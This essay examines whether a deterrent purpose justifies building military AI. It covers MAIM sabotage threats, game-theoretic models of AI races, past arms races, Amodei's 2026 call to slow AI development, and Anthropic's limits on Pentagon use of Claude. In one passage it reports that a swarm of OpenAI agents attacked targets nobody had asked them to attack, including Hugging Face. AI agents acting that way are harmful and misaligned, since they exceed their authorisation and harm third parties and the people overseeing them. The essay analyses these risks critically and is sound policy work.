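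Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to act against a rival's AI project before it succeeds. This is mostly deterrence by denial, since it lowers the rival's chance of gaining from a race for superintelligence.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is about 70 per cent likely. It must then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, which he puts at 60 per cent. The United States must then back down instead of risking a world war, which he also puts at 60 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's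 judgements, and the claims affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back. But they show how someone can think each claim is more likely than not and still doubt the prediction.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may not be severe enough to deter. A country loses its project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. In the condition for restraint, zero is the value of an attempt that fails and draws no further response. If stopping leaves a country no better off than that, *S* is also zero, and any chance of success makes racing worthwhile unless the saboteur does additional damage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there would be additional damage, because a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and its defiance would justify harsher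 measures. They add that MAIM would still be useful even if it only steered states away from the most dangerous methods.

Other critics say nobody will know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where AI systems carry out AI research without any human help. Delaney answers that a country could approach that point in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack, and David Abecassis argues that the final stretch might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think most forecasts allow months or years. They also argue that vague threats can deter, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival might not notice that a laboratory's last human researchers had stopped making the decisions. MAIM therefore depends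 heavily on spying or inspections.

The most serious objection is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that states would spy on and sabotage each other anyway, with fewer rules. They are partly right, but their plan also discourages states from protecting their projects too heavily, which would leave them more exposed to a rival that panics over bad intelligence. Assurance is also essential here. Delaney expects the United States to accept limits more readily if China does too, but neither could trust the other's promise without a way to check it.

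Karp treats deterrence as a reason to build the most advanced AI before anyone else does. Under MAIM, rivals would threaten force to prevent any state from gaining an exclusive lead in that AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. If their reasoning is right, deterrence is a reason not to build the most advanced AI alone. Their reasoning still leaves room for some military AI, because a state that wants to threaten sabotage needs good cyber weapons and may well use AI to make them.

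## What happens if one side holds back?

Karp's case for building military AI depends on a prediction about adversaries, that "They will proceed." That prediction is a good reason to build only if three things are true: rivals intend to build regardless of what we do, their lead would put us in danger, and building our own systems would reduce that danger. Any of these can be false even if the others are true. A rival may be building only because it sees us building. It may be determined to build but have no wish to attack. Or it may be both determined and hostile, but building the same weapon would not protect us.

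### Who "they" are

People use "if we don't, they will" to mean two different things. For an engineer or a company, "they" usually means other people who would do the same work for the same customer. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that many safety researchers feel trapped: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). For a government, "they" means a foreign rival that might use the finished system against it.

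When Google dropped Project Maven, Palantir took over the work and the Pentagon still got its software, so Google's refusal did little to expose the United States to China. But this also weakens the patriotic case for staying. If an equally good replacement would arrive in three months, an engineer's decision to stay or leave makes about three months' difference to the project, whether the project is good or bad.

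The excuse that someone else would do the work is weaker when few others can. If only two or three companies can train the most capable models, one refusal might delay a system by many months, and the others might follow the example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a strategy that relies on this kind of influence. His "race to the top" means showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that competitors copy its safety practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages its competitors to do the same.

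A government can't assume that another country will build its defences for it. If the United States doesn't build a defence, its allies might supply part of one, but China certainly won't. For a government deciding whether to hold back, its rival's response matters most.

### Two games

Game theory offers a simple way to see what states disagree about. Each number in the table is what an outcome is worth to one side, and the rival faces the same payoffs. The two games differ only in the value of building alone.

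| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We build, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| We build, in the stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. Building gets it 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both sides therefore build and get 2 each, though both would have preferred the 4 they could have had by holding back together. Neither side can rely much on the other's promise to hold back, since each gains by breaking it.

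The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a hare alone. Here a state prefers to hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two-thirds. A state that is 80 per cent confident should hold back, and one that is 50 per cent confident should build, even if they want exactly the same things.

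Much of the dispute about racing is over whether building alone is worth 5 or 3. Someone who expects a lead in AI to bring lasting security will say 5. Someone who expects it to frighten the rival into attacking, or to produce a system that nobody can control, will say 3 or less. The answer also depends on the system. Taiwan would surely want short-range drones even if China built none, because China would still have the larger army. But a country whose rival held back might reasonably prefer to hold back too, rather than build a superintelligence in a hurry.

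Both calculations assume that our choice doesn't affect the rival's. Suppose instead that the rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back if we do, and only 10 per cent likely if we build. Restraint is then the better choice even in the prisoner's dilemma, worth 2.4 on average against 2.3 for building. But this requires that the rival can see our restraint and cares enough to respond.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use similar tables in *Against racing to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely, and of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. They conclude that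 racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

These numbers don't quite support restraint. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are now equally good, and if the rival races, racing is still better by 1 to 0. A state with even the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. The argument for restraint needs two further claims, both of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make. They claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. If those benefits raise the payoff from mutual restraint above 3, the game becomes a stag hunt.

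### How a belief in a race can start one

In a stag hunt, fear alone can start a race. Suppose Washington and Beijing each think the other is 70 per cent likely to hold back, so both do. Then a speech about winning lowers Beijing's estimate to 60 per cent, and Beijing starts to build. Washington sees the new data centres and builds too. Both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, although neither wanted a race. In this security dilemma, each side can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to build.

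Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. Governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach much the same view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened export controls to let China buy some advanced chips.

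The history of earlier arms races gives both sides of this argument something to cite.

### The German bomb

The effort to build an atomic bomb began with fear of a rival. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. They wrote that no shelter would protect people from it, so the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb.

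Germany had a uranium project, but in 1942 the German army gave up hope of a bomb in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 Allied investigators learned from documents found in Strasbourg how little progress the project had made.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he left. Almost nobody followed him. By his account, some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

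Starting the Manhattan Project was defensible because nobody in London or Washington could rule out a German bomb in 1941, and a Nazi monopoly would have been a catastrophe. But the project continued for new purposes after that threat disappeared. Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb's development, so his case also illustrates how little one replaceable engineer can change by leaving.

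### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev's boasts encouraged the fear that the United States was falling behind, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was well ahead.

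The American build-up continued anyway and eventually produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which had just backed down over Cuba from a position of weakness, built even faster. By 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, so the gap Kennedy had warned of now existed, partly because of what both sides had done since.

### Soviet biological weapons

Sometimes a rival really does have the weapons programme that the other side fears. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and Moscow then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and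 the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments knew little about the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

In this case, the Soviet Union went ahead with anthrax weapons while the United States held back. Matching them would not have protected anyone from a Soviet anthrax attack. Vaccines and detectors offered some protection, and the United States could threaten nuclear retaliation for any attack. It lost little by holding back alone, because an anthrax weapon would have added little to the protection and deterrence it already had.

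The Soviet programme also involved a security dilemma. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he visited the former American sites in 1991. Nixon's restraint didn't reassure Alibek because he didn't know it was genuine.

These cases make it hard to accept Karp's prediction as a general rule, since rivals sometimes proceed and sometimes don't. They also suggest that the value of matching a rival's weapon depends on what the weapon does. Hacking tools can make a country safer by helping it find flaws in its own software before an intruder does, so matching a rival's hacking tools makes more sense than matching its anthrax weapons.

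### The 2026 argument over slowing down

According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei thought in January 2026 that slowing AI down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. On 12 September he called on the industry to increase its models' capabilities more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that this development could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

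His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he was not proposing to stop development and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

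Eleven days later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". MeriTalk reports that Stanley acknowledged AI's risks but wanted to maintain American dominance. Under Amodei's plan, the Pentagon would keep every system it has and companies would go on training better ones, so "disarmament" describes it poorly. The word better fits a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place. But even Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause for both countries.

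Trump rejected a slowdown too. After meeting Xi that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the American lead, which he thinks gives the country time to work on safety.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. In a November sequel to his essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so China has to take part. He would have the United States pause research first to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race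 regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. In terms of the games, Lifland would give up a few months of the lead to raise *p*, which is a reasonable bet in a stag hunt as long as the pause is short enough to reverse.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the AI industry should police itself. Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its lead. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a good reason for governments to set the pace.

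Beijing has the same suspicion about Washington. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Amodei's conditions make it easy to read the proposal that way. A plan to slow down while denying the rival the means of catching up may be prudent, but it gives the rival very little assurance.

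### How close China is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Epoch compares release dates, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk estimates that the real lead is about two months longer.

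America's leading laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China's. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. They also learn from published research and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

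This dependence weakens the claim that China will proceed whatever America does, because a follower that learns from the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

Limits on American computing power would shorten the lead more. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out at just over three months per doubling. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, their lead from computing would fall to just under 10 months, or about three after subtracting the 6.5 months that distillation recovers. A second halving would eliminate those three months. This arithmetic is rough, but it fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up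 a good part of the lead without necessarily eliminating it.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures. With a lead of only six to nine months, he said, "every month counts" (80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*). He would be right if the leader's progress did not affect the follower's.

### What China is building

A country can lead in general models without leading in military AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind and putting them into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than America does. According to the post, Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence.

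China has been open about wanting AI for its armed forces. It said in its 2019 defence white paper that war was moving towards "intelligentised" forms, and it displayed uncrewed aircraft, large undersea drones and four-legged robots at its military parade in September 2025. The parade revealed little about how well the software works, but it would be rash to expect China to give up such systems if America did.

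Karp's prediction is probably right about drones and targeting software, the things he most wants to build, but much more doubtful about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public", and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide. But a secret programme to overtake America would need enormous computing power, and China is short of advanced chips.

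The danger of a Chinese lead depends on what China would do with it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in January that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", though he named AI companies as the next danger. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI. Surveillance and repression would harm people in China most directly, and they don't by themselves show that Beijing would attack anyone. Taiwan faces a concrete military danger, but the American homeland is much safer as long as US nuclear forces can retaliate.

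### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a mistake even if most of what advocates of a race believe is true: that AGI is possible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, and that national security depends on who gets it.

Opponents of an AI race argue that if it doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before a better one replaces it, so researchers have half as long to learn from it how to make the next one safe. They also argue that finding a model dangerous in a test is of little use if competition keeps the developer from holding it back.

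They also point out that making AI obedient would remove only some of the danger. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a rival could start a war to stop it from being finished. The lead may also be worth less than it looks, since a rival can erase much of it by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre.

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, distinguish three dangers: a rival may overtake, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of AI. The last has no real precedent in earlier arms races, since neither superpower in 1961 had to worry that its missiles would pursue aims of their own.

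Advocates of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study. Amodei makes this point about the pause proposed in 2023, writing that studying the risks on the models of that time would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for such research and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the argument from safety research now favours slowing down.

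The best reply is that a lead gives a country time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right, and could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes both that China would let America get so far ahead without attacking and that an American government would use its lead for safety. They add that a monopoly might help a would-be dictator at home. Trump has refused to slow down while claiming a lead of a year or more, which supports their doubt that a government would use its lead for safety.

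Neither paper shows that Karp is wrong if a rival will race no matter what. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain of that, and Karp says he is certain. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, which is persuasive for superintelligence. Their arguments are much weaker when applied to a sea drone that Taiwan might use to sink a landing ship, because a drone that failed could kill people but could not take control of anything else.

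### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Their governments also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries. These measures don't limit what either side builds, though the channel could help after a malfunction.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect competition over AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*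 (2026) quotes as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

As Bessent describes it, the commitment is easy to keep because both countries' generals already expect to decide when a major operation starts. After that, thousands of drones could choose their own targets without breaking the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have not decided which operations count as major.

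### Whether anyone could check

Inspections help by warning a state that its rival is building. Suppose this warning let a state that held back alone start building before its rival's lead became dangerous, raising the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5. In the stag hunt, the state would then need to be only one-third confident that its rival would hold back, instead of two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is still better whatever the rival does, so the agreement also needs penalties, such as severe economic sanctions, large enough to make building alone worth less than 4.

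The superpowers managed to limit missiles in 1972 largely because they could count each other's silos by satellite. Satellites can also find the largest AI data centres because of their size and electricity use, and inspectors could count the chips inside. This would be a reasonable way to check a limit on training the most powerful models, though it would not work forever. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

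Limits on what AI can do are harder to check than limits on chips. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability, so governments might disagree about whether a model had crossed an agreed line. Access is also difficult. According to thezvi, AI companies have not given even Anthropic's evaluators everything that employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory could expect to see far less.

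Military software is even harder to inspect, because an update could change what a drone does hours after an inspector approved it. Inspectors would also need to examine the code the drone uses to find targets, and what they learned would help their own side fool the drone.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to develop better verification technology now, although they aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile. They also want to extend America's lead over China to gain time and negotiating leverage. The two aims may conflict, because Beijing has less reason to accept inspectors if it suspects the agreement will keep it permanently behind.

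A limit on the largest data centres would be the easiest to check for now. It would mainly slow a race to superintelligence and do very little to restrain the drones and targeting software that armed forces are already buying.

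## When does a deterrent purpose make building permissible?

Building military AI could be wrong even if Karp were right that nuclear weapons kept the peace, that AI can do the same, and that rivals will build it whatever anyone else does. A threat can prevent most wars but make the remaining ones far worse, and there may be things nobody should ever threaten to do.

### What an expected toll leaves out

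Take a country that faces a 20 per cent chance of a war that would kill 60 million people. It builds a deterrent that cuts the chance to 2 per cent, but a war fought with the new weapons would kill a billion. Multiplying each chance by the number of deaths gives the expected toll:

- without the deterrent, 0.20 × 60 million = 12 million
- with the deterrent, 0.02 × 1 billion = 20 million

The deterrent prevents nine wars out of ten, yet on average 8 million more people die with it than without it. It would have to cut the chance of war to 1.2 per cent for the average death tolls to be equal. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because nobody knows how likely a third world war would have been without nuclear weapons.

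Even with perfect numbers, a count of deaths would be incomplete, because people also build weapons to avoid conquest. Suppose that without the deterrent there is also a 10 per cent chance that a rival conquers the country and its allies, which together have 300 million people. The expected number of people living under foreign rule is then 30 million. The deterrent is the better choice for anyone who thinks being conquered is more than about 27 per cent as bad as being killed, since 8 million is about 27 per cent of 30 million. Many Poles in 1939 would have put the figure much higher, while someone facing a milder conqueror might put it close to zero.

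An expected death toll also doesn't account for who dies. A billion deaths would include many people in countries that had no part in the conflict and never agreed to the risk. So many deaths might also leave people not yet born with a lower chance of survival. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing, 2023) explains that the political scientist Joseph Nye bases his nuclear ethics on a duty to give future generations roughly equal chances of survival. An expected toll also counts the people a government kills the same as the people it fails to save, though most moral traditions distinguish between the two.

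### May a government threaten what it would be wrong to do?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a government that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill huge numbers of innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka asked whether the government is morally permitted to form the intention.

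Many people would deny that a deterrent purpose can make building permissible, because they accept what philosophers call the wrongful intentions principle. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions*, a doctoral thesis, explains that this principle forbids planning to do something in a given situation if it would be wrong to do it then. Kavka thought the principle fails for deterrence. We usually condemn an intention because it leads to a bad act, but a deterrent intention makes the act less likely, since it is meant to prevent the attack that would trigger the act. In the later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka wrote that such "evil" intentions "may pave the road to heaven".

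Two more paradoxes follow. A rational and good leader can't sincerely intend to retaliate, because they know they would have a decisive reason not to when the time came. So only someone less rational or less good can form that intention, even though forming it is the right thing to do. It also seems to follow that a good leader ought to become worse, perhaps by learning to hate the enemy.

One reply is that real deterrence seldom involves Kavka's paradox. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka about the paradox but denied that every case of deterrence involves it. An arsenal can deter simply by existing, because no enemy can be sure its owner won't use it. A more practical reply is that a government's intention consists of trained crews, target lists and standing orders rather than a private thought, and any of these could produce the wrongful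 act through an accident or a panic. Kavka's argument shows that a terrible threat could be permissible if it were very unlikely to fail, but not that the threats of the Cold War met that standard. The argument applies even less well to an automated launch system, because such a system would remove the leader's last chance to spare the innocent after deterrence had failed.

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), justified deterrence by necessity, arguing that a state may set aside the ban on attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency". According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, the state must be the victim of aggression and about to lose, and defeat must be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of human rights. The standard example is Britain's bombing of German cities when it faced Hitler almost alone, though Walzer thought the emergency had passed well before most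 of the bombing. He also thought nuclear weapons made the emergency permanent. Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, quotes Walzer's reluctant conclusion: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it".

But a permanent emergency is hard to tell from ordinary rivalry. Britain in 1940 faced an army across the Channel, whereas most countries with nuclear weapons today do not face imminent defeat. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether our enemies could invoke supreme emergency too. If they can, two frightened governments could each feel entitled to threaten the other's cities. In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz contrasts Walzer's position with the view that no emergency can override the protection of civilians.

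The US Catholic bishops' 1983 letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, condemned attacks on cities but did not demand that the United States give up its nuclear arsenal at once. According to Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, the bishops gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. In their view, the United States could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs. It had to seek an arsenal sufficient to deter rather than a superior one, and judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely.

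A condition means little if governments can break it without consequence. The Jesuit magazine America later complained that the nuclear powers had institutionalised deterrence instead of moving towards disarmament, and that the United States was spending more than $30 billion a year on its weapons. In 2017 Pope Francis went further than the bishops and condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons. A defender of the bishops could reply that arsenals shrank greatly after the Cold War. But the bishops set no deadline, so no government ever had to admit that the transition to disarmament had failed.

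John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected every compromise of this kind in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that killing the innocent is always wrong and that nuclear deterrence requires a real willingness to do it, whether in trading strikes on cities or in a final retaliation. Bluffing wouldn't avoid the problem, because even if the president were bluffing, the officers below would have to be willing to kill. *Just Say No*, a hostile review in Crisis Magazine, notes that all three grant that deterrence had "worked". They also thought the West had a duty to oppose the Soviet Union, and The New York Review of Books describes the conflict between that duty and the duty not to kill the innocent as the book's central dilemma. They concluded that the West should give up its deterrent even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

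This position has the advantage that no new evidence about the long peace could undermine it, but it requires a country to risk conquest to avoid a wrongful intention. The ethicist James Turner Johnson, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, called the argument compelling within its own framework but wrong. In his view, the three philosophers had merged civilian immunity, a historical rule with practical origins, with an absolute ban on killing the innocent. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but the argument from wrongful intention isn't one of them. That seems right if the intention prevents the killing, but it is much less clear if the weapons might go off by mistake.

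### A deterrent in daily use

All of these arguments concern nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. Defenders of the arguments can say that a nuclear arsenal succeeds only if it stays unused, and one of Nye's rules is never to treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons. But armed forces already treat AI as normal. A navy that buys ship-tracking software to deter an invasion can also use it to plan an attack, and it has reasons to do so, because use in war improves the software and shows rivals that it works. So a deterrent purpose explains why a government bought a system but doesn't limit the system to deterrence.

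The war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest example. The US military confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* summarises newspaper reports that Anthropic's model Claude ran inside Maven. According to those reports, the system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

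On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, though reports of the total differ. It is less certain whether AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said in March that people had compiled the target list from old intelligence. Analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance that showed part of a Revolutionary Guard compound had become a school. Software that compared satellite images might have caught the change.

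In a later account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation into an unreleased Pentagon review. The review found that outdated images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed, which is a weaker claim than the one in the headline. The two accounts are compatible, since people may have written the faulty list and confidence in the software may have left too few people checking it. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI system picked out the school.

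The campaign is also poor evidence for Karp's claim that an enemy who knows how much pain war will bring decides against it. O'Connor reports that almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and that the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in the same article, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war doesn't prove that such strikes could never deter, because making a government give in is harder than deterring it, but other governments have now seen Iran endure 13,000 strikes without surrendering.

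### Threatening only soldiers

Deterrence by denial seems to avoid the nuclear paradox. If Taiwan threatens to sink landing ships full of invading soldiers, it threatens something it would have every right to do, so nobody has to become wicked to intend it. Even strict critics of nuclear deterrence leave room for this. Grisez (1982) objected to the American deterrent because the threat contained an intent to kill innocent people, not because the weapons were deadly or nuclear, or because they deterred.

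Deterrence is the best moral argument for military AI, and it is sound for a weapon that can do little except stop an invasion. But it doesn't cover much of what armed forces buy, because software that recognises a landing ship can be adapted to recognise a barracks. An army that intends to kill only soldiers can also kill children through carelessness. The Minab missiles were aimed at what planners believed was a military compound.

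Speed makes this worse even if the software is accurate. Suppose analysts working by hand choose 1,000 targets and get 1 per cent wrong, or 10 mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them strike 13,000 targets, they make 65 mistakes. The campaign is then more dangerous to bystanders even though each strike is safer. Only the value of the extra 12,000 strikes could justify that, and planners can't assume that striking more targets brings them closer to winning.

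### Anthropic's two conditions

A builder may be able to limit how a system is used even if the system's purpose does not. Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude is the best test so far.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but insisted on keeping these two prohibitions. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race* cites a New York Times report that the list of restrictions had started at 25 pages.

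Amodei explained the conditions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI, because the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

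According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having the right to decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, later said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission if it ever needed an exception. Officers can't wait for a company's approval in the middle of a battle, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a government. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but said the company could not in good conscience drop the two conditions.

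On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed up to six months for the phase-out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of military systems. The bombing of Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use.

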